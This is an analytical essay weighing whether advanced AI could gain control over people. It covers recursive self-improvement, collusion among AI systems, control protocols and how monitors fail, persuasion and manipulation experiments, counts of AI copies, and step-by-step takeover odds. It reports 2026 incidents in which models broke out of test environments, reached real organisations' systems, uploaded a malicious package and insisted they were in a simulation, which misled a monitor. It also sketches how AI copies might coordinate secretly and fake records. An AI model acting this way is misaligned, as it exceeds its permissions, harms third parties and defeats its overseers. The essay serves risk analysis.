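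A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but weak evidence about *r*. When AI systems take over more of the work, total research effort jumps, and progress speeds up for a while even if *r* is below 1. Ord notes that nobody can tell from a limited period of accelerating growth whether the growth will run away. Anthropic's researchers also still use AI mainly as an assistant, whereas the model describes AI doing all the research.

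The finding surprised many forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), his median estimate for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. If Erdil is right, defenders will probably have more than a decade, but a 20% chance of having little more than two years is still a good reason to prepare.

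### People with AI tools

The leading system's opponents will also have AI, however fast that system improves. Barak and Edelman think a takeover requires two hypotheses to be true, because the AI would have to overpower future people, who will have AI systems that pursue short-term goals such as writing secure software. The first hypothesis is that someone will create a powerful AI with long-term goals. The second, which they consider much more doubtful, is that in several key domains *only* AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful.

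Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. If long-term planning gives the all-AI firm little advantage, the two should be fairly evenly matched. They add that engineers may be able to extract the useful parts of a long-term system without its goals, and that people can check work they couldn't have done themselves, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took physicists decades to discover.

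Checking works best for proofs and programs, though. Long-term strategies are much harder to judge in advance, so the human chief executive could check the AI engineers' designs much more easily than the AI advisers' plans.

Grace also thinks the standard of comparison should rise as tools improve. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 with an image generator. She lists three advantages that an agent might keep:

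- Nobody may be able to build an equally capable tool without creating an agent.
- An agent can take the final goal into account at every step, whereas a tool sees only its own part of the task.
- An agent can use its abilities more smoothly than a person can use a separate tool.

The third advantage matters most for quick, minor tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but anyone making a large investment has time to find a calculator. Grace therefore expects agents to do best in rapidly changing situations, and people with tools to stay close behind on large projects such as scientific research. By that reasoning, a cyberattack that was over in minutes would favour the AI side more than a contest lasting several years.

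Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) goes further and questions whether anyone needs a single superintelligent agent. He pictures a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some would develop new services, so AI could improve AI without any one system rewriting itself. People could then use superhuman abilities without facing a superhuman opponent.

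Companies have since built agents anyway, because customers want systems that finish whole jobs without supervision. METR found that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mostly by assisting people, which is closer to Drexler's picture. But METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people's power over their surroundings comes much more from technology than from their brains, and that AI is one more technology that extends this power, so comparing AI with an unaided person is misleading. They also doubt that AI can greatly outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion, especially when those people work in teams with simple tools. Their prediction about forecasting still holds, but only narrowly,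 because the best AI systems are now roughly level with expert forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations change slowly and cautious industries demand proof of safety. This would slow any AI system that needed people to adopt it. It could also slow defence if hospitals and power companies took years to install the AI tools that would protect them.

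### What happened to human and engine teams in chess

Chess once seemed to support the idea that people with machines would stay ahead of machines alone. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs used three computers to make up for a large difference in skill and won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with their own machines.

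Barak and Edelman write that teams of people and programs consistently beat programs alone at chess in the 1990s and 2000s, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared. They presume that the people would now contribute nothing. A commenter on Grace's essay expects people to become a "third wheel" in other areas too, once two AI systems can work together faster than a person and an AI system can.

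Experiments suggest that the pattern extends beyond chess. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, people tended to make the result worse, often because they overruled it when they shouldn't have. The combinations did better at creating things than at making decisions.

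These tasks were mostly short, and the person and the AI worked from much the same information. In politics, an official may know things that aren't recorded on any computer, such as which colleague can keep a secret. Officials also have legal authority, which chess players don't need. So people may stay useful for longer in government than they did in chess, though perhaps not because they are better at choosing what to do.

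The chess result is also less alarming than it sounds, because a person who contributes nothing can still copy the program's moves and usually draw. People defending themselves could likewise rely on AI systems that were better at defence than they were, if they could trust them. A chess program is certain to be designed to win for its user's side and for nothing else. A government that followed an AI system's advice on everything would have much less assurance that the system was working only towards the government's success. Checking each recommendation would give it more assurance but would also slow its response, and a fast-moving attacker wouldn't have that delay.

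### How far behind are the rivals?

Defenders' access to equally capable AI depends on how far ahead the leading developer is. Among models the public can use, the lead is small, and OpenAI and Anthropic score about the same on benchmarks. Chinese companies are further behind but make the best *open-weight* models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

In October 2025 Epoch estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The two averages cover different sets of models. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind. METR suspects that some developers might tune their models to the benchmarks, in which case the true lag is longer.

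Developers also have models that nobody outside can use. METR's report refers to three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. The oldest had existed for over three months when the report came out. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that the acceleration is visible only when these models are included. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, in the spring, and otherwise continued as before.

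Outsiders may therefore learn about a growing gap months late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and it says the public version of the August report understated the acceleration under way.

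A lag of a few months can still be a large gap in ability if progress is fast enough. A rival six months behind would lack a year's worth of progress at the 2024 pace if progress were twice as fast as it was then, and five years' worth if it were ten times as fast. Ord lists this larger gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, since it could let the winner take everything.

The effect is much stronger if progress keeps accelerating. Suppose two companies follow the earlier model, in which the first doubling takes one month, and the second company starts three months after the first. With *r* = 1.5, the leader has completed ten doublings 4.4 months after it starts and the rival about 1.4, so the leader's software is almost 400 times better. With *r* = 0.7, it is only about 3.5 times better at that point.

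This calculation assumes the rival learns nothing from the leader. In practice, companies hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and train models on the output of better ones. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would make any country's lead short-lived. But a company that keeps its best models and methods to itself gives rivals less to copy, and a few months may be too short for spies to steal a method and engineers to make it work.

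The lead may also shrink without any copying. If software levels off at the same limit for everyone, the rival reaches that limit three months after the leader. The leader then has three months to use its advantage, and some of what it might want to do, such as building factories, could take longer.

### Would rival AI systems protect people?

Several AI systems of similar ability might keep one another in check. If one tried to seize control, the others could lose what they wanted, so they would have a reason to report it or resist. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI systems with short-term goals to monitor other systems. They expect a future with much conflict and competition, like the present, in which all sides have advanced technology and no system dominates the rest.

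Yudkowsky thinks highly capable AI systems would cooperate with each other and exclude people. Two systems that could inspect each other's code might be able to confirm that each would keep a bargain, and then share the world's resources instead of fighting over them. People couldn't make such a bargain, because the systems couldn't inspect their minds and people might have little to offer.

Historically, rivalry between stronger powers has protected weaker peoples in some cases but not in others. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas to divide the newly discovered lands outside Europe between them, and their rivalry did not protect the people who lived there. But some weaker states have survived for a long time between stronger ones that each wanted to keep the other out. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent in the 19th century partly because it lay between British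 and French colonies.

Rivalry protects people only if at least one capable system would rather report a plot than share in the gains. This becomes more likely as more systems with different goals have to take part. If a plan needs ten systems and each has an independent 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that none does is 0.8^10, or about 11%. But if the ten are copies of one model, they will probably all make the same choice, and the chance that none reports it stays close to 80%. In a 2022 essay on preventing collusion, Drexler therefore recommends using systems with different designs, training and tasks, and limiting what they can say to one another.

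So far AI systems have been unreliable partners. In the simulated vending-machine contest, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol broke a price agreement it had made. This is weak evidence against durable cooperation, because the systems had little at stake and no way to enforce the deal. More capable systems could have more at stake and find ways to enforce their agreements.

Researchers have also tried to make it risky for AI models to cooperate with each other against their overseers. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 write programs, some with hidden flaws that an attacker could exploit, while another copy checked them. Because two copies of a misaligned model might cooperate to let the flaws through, the researchers had a weaker, trusted model plant flaws of its own, so that they could catch a checker that ignored flaws. This works only if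 the checker can't tell the planted flaws from the real ones, which becomes harder to ensure as the capability gap between the trusted model and the checker grows.

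## Can a lead in capability be turned into control?

An AI system that pulled far ahead, with no rival system or monitor to stop it, would still have to turn its ability into power over people who object. Dean Ball thinks it would fail at this stage because a takeover has too many steps that intelligence alone can't complete. The system would need capital, as well as knowledge that people deliberately hide. It would have to influence economies and other systems that even a superintelligence can't predict well, and it would repeatedly face procedures that require a person's approval.

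Ball thinks this would stop even a misaligned system that no developer or government had tried to restrain. Yudkowsky has long described a superintelligence that designs genetic material, which then leads to molecular machines capable of taking over the world. Ball says he would support a ban on AI development if he believed that an AI system could get from today's knowledge to working molecular machines more or less overnight. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether there is a plan with so few steps that money, secrets and permission hardly matter.

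The journalist Timothy Lee makes a similar case in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Understanding AI. Lee takes superhuman AI seriously and agrees that nobody can reliably give such a system the right goals. He thinks the book's weakest part is its claim that the system would become powerful enough to kill everyone.

Lee finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody, however clever, could have predicted from natural selection that peacocks would grow enormous tails, and they think AI training is unpredictable in the same way. Yet they also guess that a superintelligence could learn to design new forms of life in less than a week. Lee replies that living things are too complex for anyone to control without slow experiments. However, an engineer can choose a design whose behaviour she understands, as with other unpredictable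 systems.

Readers argued about this under an earlier article on Understanding AI. One said that a million AI systems could design a rocket very quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Another replied that engineers build new kinds of skyscraper without first watching prototypes collapse. They can do this because of their long experience with steel and concrete. An AI system that had to act quickly would therefore do best with plans made from well-understood parts, but those plans would also be easier for defenders to anticipate.

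Lee also points out that clever people often end up serving powerful ones. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Governments owned the uranium plants and the listening stations, so the scientists' ideas strengthened Roosevelt and Churchill. But the scientists weren't trying to seize power, so their careers don't show what would have happened if they had been.

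### The argument about checkpoints

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct a related argument that a superintelligence can threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints, and that people could stop it at each one. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it get hold of weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

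Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that remain once the system exists are weak. A superintelligence, by definition, greatly exceeds people at planning, persuasion and science. It could make money on the financial markets, break into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so involved in running power grids and banks that shutting it down would disrupt all of society.

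Most of this reply relies on the definition. A system that is much better than people at planning will find better plans, but that doesn't mean any of them will beat a particular bank's security or hide a data centre. The point about disruption is stronger because it requires much less of the system. Officials would hesitate to switch off something that hospitals and banks relied on, even if it were no cleverer than they were.

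Swoboda and colleagues find the first checkpoint, whether to build a superintelligence at all, more promising. To use it, people would have to recognise a dangerous system before building it and then agree not to build it. Both are difficult. Models have gained abilities that their developers didn't expect, and when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

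The checkpoint argument also establishes less than its supporters need. Its conclusion is that people *could* prevent a catastrophe, and Swoboda and colleagues largely agree. Whether people *would* do so depends on how often they miss a checkpoint and what happens after they catch an attempt.

### Ten steps at 80%

Neither side puts numbers on the steps, but an example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a takeover has ten steps and the system has an 80% chance of completing each one. If it gets one attempt at each, the chance that the whole plan works is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

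Now suppose it can try each step up to three times, and the attempts are independent. It fails a step only if all three attempts fail, so its chance of completing the step is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The chance that the whole plan works is 0.992^10, or about 92%. The plan now usually succeeds because the system can retry, even though its capability and the obstacles are unchanged.

The 92% figure assumes that nobody reacts to a failure. Let *d* be the chance that a failed attempt alerts people who then stop the whole plan. The chance of completing one step within three attempts is

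0.8 × (1 + 0.2(1 − *d*) + (0.2(1 − *d*))²)

and raising this to the tenth power gives the chance for the whole plan:

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the plan | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 25% | 53% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 100% | 11% |

Defenders can therefore reduce the danger without making any step harder. If they notice and act on half of the failures, the system's chance of success falls from 92% to 30%.

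Repeated attempts at a step may also all fail for the same reason. Suppose that each step has a 10% chance of being impossible, perhaps because the necessary secret exists only on paper in a safe. When the step is possible, each attempt works eight times out of nine, so the first attempt still has an 80% chance overall. With three attempts at each step, the plan now works only 34% of the time. Unlimited attempts would raise this to just 35%, because trying again doesn't help with an impossible step.

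The 11% figure is also sensitive to the number of steps and the chance of success at each. With five steps instead of ten, it rises to 33%. With ten steps and a 95% chance of success at each, it is 60%, and at 98% it is 82%. A large lead in ability might raise the chance at every step, so Ball's long list of steps is reassuring only if some of them remain difficult for a very capable system.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. But a system that can deceive one bank can probably deceive another. Suppose the system's chance of success is equally likely to be 99% at every step or 61% at every step. The average is still 80%, but a ten-step plan works about 46% of the time, about four times the 11% found by multiplying.

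### Persuasion experiments

An AI system without a body would need people to act for it, so most takeover stories depend on persuasion. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81% higher than in a debate between two people. Without those facts, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over a human debater.

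Much larger experiments published in *Science* suggest that personal information matters less than this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people in a control group. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point.

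The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts and claims that seemed to support the argument. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

They also estimated that a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power would shift opinions by only about 3 points more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in how much they shifted opinions. These results give no sign that persuasion improves explosively as models grow, although better training could still improve it considerably.

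Comparisons with skilled people matter more for a capability gap. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and could win up to £1,000.

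| Persuader | Preparation or experience | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Another 8 hours or so, practising with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
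| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

None of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually was reliably more persuasive than AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI could greatly outperform trained people at persuasion, and that doubt now looks mistaken for text conversations. But the debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the models wrote almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The models seem to have won through the volume of their arguments, with no sign of special insight into people.

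An AI system doesn't have to handicap itself in this way, and it can talk to millions of people at once. People also might not catch it lying. In the same experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

Most of the effect wore off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human conversations from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations over several months would make the change last.

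A participant in the discussion on Understanding AI expects AI to be a poor persuader because it starts with no friends and can't meet anyone in person. The experiments show that AI can still persuade better than expert strangers when both communicate by text, but not that it could persuade better than a colleague whom someone has trusted for years. The people in these studies had also agreed to a long conversation for pay, whereas a general could delete political messages from an unknown account.

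### From opinions to conduct

Changing someone's opinion about housing policy is different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested both on 14,779 people in Britain. After talking to a model about a real petition, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. Signing was a real action because they had to give their names and email addresses, but it took little effort.

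The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Instructing the AI to provide information worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause. Its effect on what people did was concentrated among existing supporters, so it mostly got sympathisers to act and rarely got opponents to act for a cause they opposed.

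In the comparison with experts, participants also received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. Four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. The model's initial effect was impressive, at about three times the canvassers', but giving an extra 21 pence to a well-known charity doesn't harm the giver.

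Two other studies come closer to steering people against their own interests. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people an AI assistant to help with imaginary decisions. Some assistants had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option. In emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with someone close, about 42% of people with a manipulative assistant switched to a harmful option, compared with 13% of those with a neutral one. For purchases, the figures were about 60% and roughly a third. Adding established psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched. Most participants thought the manipulative assistants had been helpful.

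These participants had nothing at stake and no reason to suspect the assistant. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, added small real commitments, including financial ones. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed by country and by subject, and the model's use of manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded. Someone planning a takeover therefore couldn't assume that a method that worked in one country or on one subject would work in another.

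A conspiracy needs fewer people than an election victory does, but they have to do much more and keep it secret. If one person in a thousand would commit a serious crime for a persuasive stranger online, an AI system that approached 100,000 people would find about 100 helpers. But if only 1% of the others reported the approach, the police would receive about 1,000 reports. Approaching people at random would expose the plan, so the system would have to choose its targets well.

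Fraudsters already use text messages to persuade people to hand over their savings, but an AI system that could pay people might not need to persuade anyone to do wrong. It could divide a dangerous project into ordinary jobs and hire people who never saw the whole. It would then have to raise the money and keep the jobs from looking suspicious to anyone who compared them.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

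Hacking could provide some of that money, and in 2026 AI systems got into real computers without authorisation. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

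Anthropic later found a fourth incident of its own and assessed the models' behaviour in detail. In each of the four, testers had asked a model to find a piece of secret information in a simulated network and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. The testers had also removed the safeguards that limit hacking by the public versions of the models.

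In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then reached a security company's database. It repeatedly said it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An internal research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but it continued in most reruns.

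These incidents establish that current models can reach real systems by working alone for 10 to 34 hours. They also show a model getting past a shortage of capital. When Claude Mythos 5 needed something it couldn't pay for, it found a free substitute, which is a small example of the second attempts that raise the chance of success from 11% to 92%.

The incidents also show the risk of relying on people to notice. The fourth took place in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it, even though the models weren't trying to hide. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other cases as severe. It also tested its monitors on the incidents. One that examines a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic's newer monitors,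 which can block actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

None of this shows that a model could gain lasting control. Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with one another, hid their actions or pursued any goal beyond the assigned exercise. An intruder that breaks into a network keeps control only if the owners fail to remove it, and they can cut connections, change passwords and rebuild the machines. An AI system would also need enough powerful computers to run on, and the owners of those computers might notice the extra electricity use and missing capacity.

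The incidents don't show that models would fail at this either, because no model seems to have tried. The incidents are good evidence about one step in a takeover but very little evidence about the later ones. The models also had the advantage of surprise, since their targets didn't know anyone was running an exercise against them.

### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that specialises in security, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team examined only whether AI would be able to kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. They started with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it.

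They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** It would be a catastrophe but would probably not kill everyone, even if AI launched every existing warhead, because people are too numerous and too widely scattered.
- **Pandemics.** The team judged extinction plausible, but isolated communities would be a major obstacle.
- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would leave some habitable places. The deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases might not, but AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

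Vermeer's team concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about but not impossible, and that it couldn't happen by accident in any of these scenarios. The AI system would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. The team thinks it would fail if it didn't meet all four requirements.

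This supports Ball's view that there are many steps, but extinction is a harder goal than takeover. If ten thousand people survived on remote islands, humanity would not be extinct, but an AI system could still rule everywhere else. RAND's researchers could also consider only threats that people already understand, so their study can't rule out the kind of shortcut Yudkowsky has in mind.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about such risks, objects that the study gets the order of events wrong. It thinks an AI system would take control first and could then take as long as it needed to kill people. Many rulers have killed large populations with simple weapons. If so, the isolated communities that make sudden extinction so difficult would offer much less protection, because the system could search for them for centuries. But the objection assumes that the system has already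 gained lasting control, which is the step Ball and Lee doubt.

### Power, chips and repair

An AI system would have to replace people's work before it could do without them. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts. People run the power stations, repair the power lines and make the chips in factories that depend on suppliers in many countries. Blake Richards and co-authors, whom Swoboda and colleagues discuss, compare AI's dependence on people to people's dependence on plants for oxygen. They argue that a superintelligence would recognise this dependence and try to keep humanity alive, at least until machines could run the entire economy.

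If 5% of a system's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have half of them after about 13 years. Electricity would be a more urgent problem, because a grid without operators or fuel deliveries might fail within days. Solar panels and batteries could keep a small data centre running for longer, but a system that moved to one would lose most of the computing power that had made it dangerous.

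Expansion would also be slow. A reader of Lee's review asks whether a superintelligence would have to spend ten years getting planning permission for another 100 gigawatts of power, as human developers might. An AI system that had already taken control could ignore the planners, but it would still need builders, turbines and transformers.

An AI system that depends on people has a reason not to kill them, but it could still rule them. Kings depended on peasants for food and still governed them, because they could separately punish each peasant who refused to work. An AI system that controlled wages, communications and the police might do the same to the engineers it depended on. It might not need force if people had willingly handed over control. The engineers would have real leverage only if enough of them stopped work together, and to organise that they would need a means of communication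 that the system couldn't read or cut off.

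## Does catastrophe require a large gap at all?

Ball, Lee, and Barak and Edelman mostly argue against the scenario in which an AI system wins because it is far more capable than people. The main reply is that AI could end human control without that advantage. There could be so many copies of it that people lose control, or people could put it in charge even if it were no cleverer than they are.

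### Karnofsky's calculation

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, makes the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He supposes that AI systems can do whatever a person could do remotely from a computer, but no better, and that they cooperate to overthrow humanity. He then estimates how many there would be.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky measures both in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for

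10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

or about 300 million years. A company that had spent a year training the system could spend the next year running about 300 million copies on the same machines. That is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and look for ways to run more copies on each one.

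Karnofsky expects that people would try to switch the machines off, so the copies would first need somewhere safe to run. Human allies could rent servers in their own names, or copies working for a company could fake the records of what they were doing. Until they were ready, the copies would mostly behave well, as rebels often do before a civil war. Running only a few copies might not help, because it would leave many computers free for any system that escaped.

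### The same calculation with recent figures

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1/2,000 of the number Karnofsky assumed. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so companies may have completed larger ones without announcing them.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimates that running GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion operations per token. It estimates the number of tokens in a day of human work in two ways. The first is based on the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on these, so a day's work would take 0.8 to 8 million.

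Suppose a token takes 250 billion operations, a day's work takes 2.5 million tokens, and a year has 250 working days. A year of one person's work then takes

250 billion × 2.5 million × 250 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations

and Grok 4's training computing would cover about 3 million such years. The most favourable of Epoch's figures raise this to about 80 million, and the least favourable lower it to about 400,000. Chips also tend to deliver fewer useful operations when running a model than when training one, which would reduce all three numbers.

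At Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second per copy, the same computing would run only about 160,000 copies for a year. His figure of 300 million depends heavily on his assumption that training human-level AI will take an extremely large amount of computing. If companies reach human level with much less, they will be able to run fewer copies at first. They will also be able to run fewer if the system must reason at great length to match an expert, since using ten times as many tokens for the same work would cut the number of workers to a tenth.

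However, a company can run its models on more hardware than it used to train them. Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 could do the work of about 7 million people, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If OpenAI kept its share of that capacity, the 7 million would become about 32 million. That assumption seems reasonable because OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If capacity kept growing at the same rate, OpenAI could do the work of 300 million people in another year and a half.

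Other forecasts give similar numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run a million copies at 50 times human speed. That is as much thinking as 50 million people do. *Counting AGIs* collects earlier guesses, including Aschenbrenner's of perhaps 100 million human equivalents.

But Epoch counts only work that current models can do. The AI systems that founded real businesses in December lost money, so 32 million of today's digital workers aren't equivalent to 32 million people. The calculation shows how quickly the number of digital workers could grow once a system could do a person's whole job.

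### How much of the thinking would go into a takeover?

Grace argues that what matters is how much AI thinking goes into taking power. Some systems will have no goals of their own. Those that do will spend most of their time on the work people give them, and some of their goals won't involve power.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the 32 million digital workers have goals and can secretly divert 2% of their time to a takeover. That amounts to 320,000 full-time conspirators, about three times the workforce of the Manhattan Project. The rest of the digital labour would still serve its owners, and some of it would be looking for conspirators. If all the copies instead turned on their owners at once, all 32 million would join the conspiracy, leaving the defenders with no digital workers. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends at least as much on coordination as on the number of copies.

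He acknowledges that he is assuming AI systems would coordinate. He also thinks a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if AI systems as a group had different goals from people and were willing to coordinate against them. Even copies of one model, which would probably share an aim, would have to agree on when to act while their owners could read their messages. Perhaps they wouldn't need messages, because each copy could expect the others to react to some public event as it did. But a single copy that acted at the wrong time would expose the others.

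Grace thinks people would be much safer if AI did only a small share of the world's thinking for a long time. Small attempts to gain power would then fail, and people would learn from them how to catch larger ones. That protection weakens if the number of digital workers grows tenfold in eighteen months.

### Putting AI in charge

In 2026 some of Ball's critics replied that people may supply the money, hidden knowledge and permission that he thinks a takeover would lack. They imagine AI running the armed forces, biological laboratories, power grids and most offices, and operating a billion robots. An AI system could reach that position without inventing molecular machines or outwitting anyone. Ball himself imagines AI so embedded in America's infrastructure that people would struggle to picture life without it.

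History has many examples of people who seized power because they were well placed to do so. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected the Roman emperor, killed the emperor Pertinax and sold his throne to the highest bidder. The guards didn't need to be cleverer than the senators, because they had the weapons and were already in the palace. But the buyer, Didius Julianus, lasted only about nine weeks, because the legions in the provinces had their own commanders and one of these commanders marched on Rome.

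Dividing command among several AI systems and people might offer similar protection, as long as the systems don't all fail in the same way. But a system in control of one army or laboratory could still kill a great many people before anyone stopped it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) suggests comparing AI systems' capabilities with people's ability to monitor and interrupt them, rather than with human intelligence. By that measure, even a fairly limited system could be out of control if people connected it to important decisions. The paper adds that delegation alone doesn't make a loss of control permanent, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the system. For example, an air force could ground its AI-controlled aircraft tomorrow if it still trained pilots, but would need years to do so safely if it had closed its flying schools.

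This answer to Ball is convincing about what an AI system could do in such a position. But measuring AI ability can't settle whether governments and companies would give a system that much authority and keep no way to take it back.

### Automated firms

Competition is one reason they might. Patel, who thinks power comes mainly from authority and trust, expects firms run by AI to outcompete other firms in the normal way, by selling better or cheaper products.

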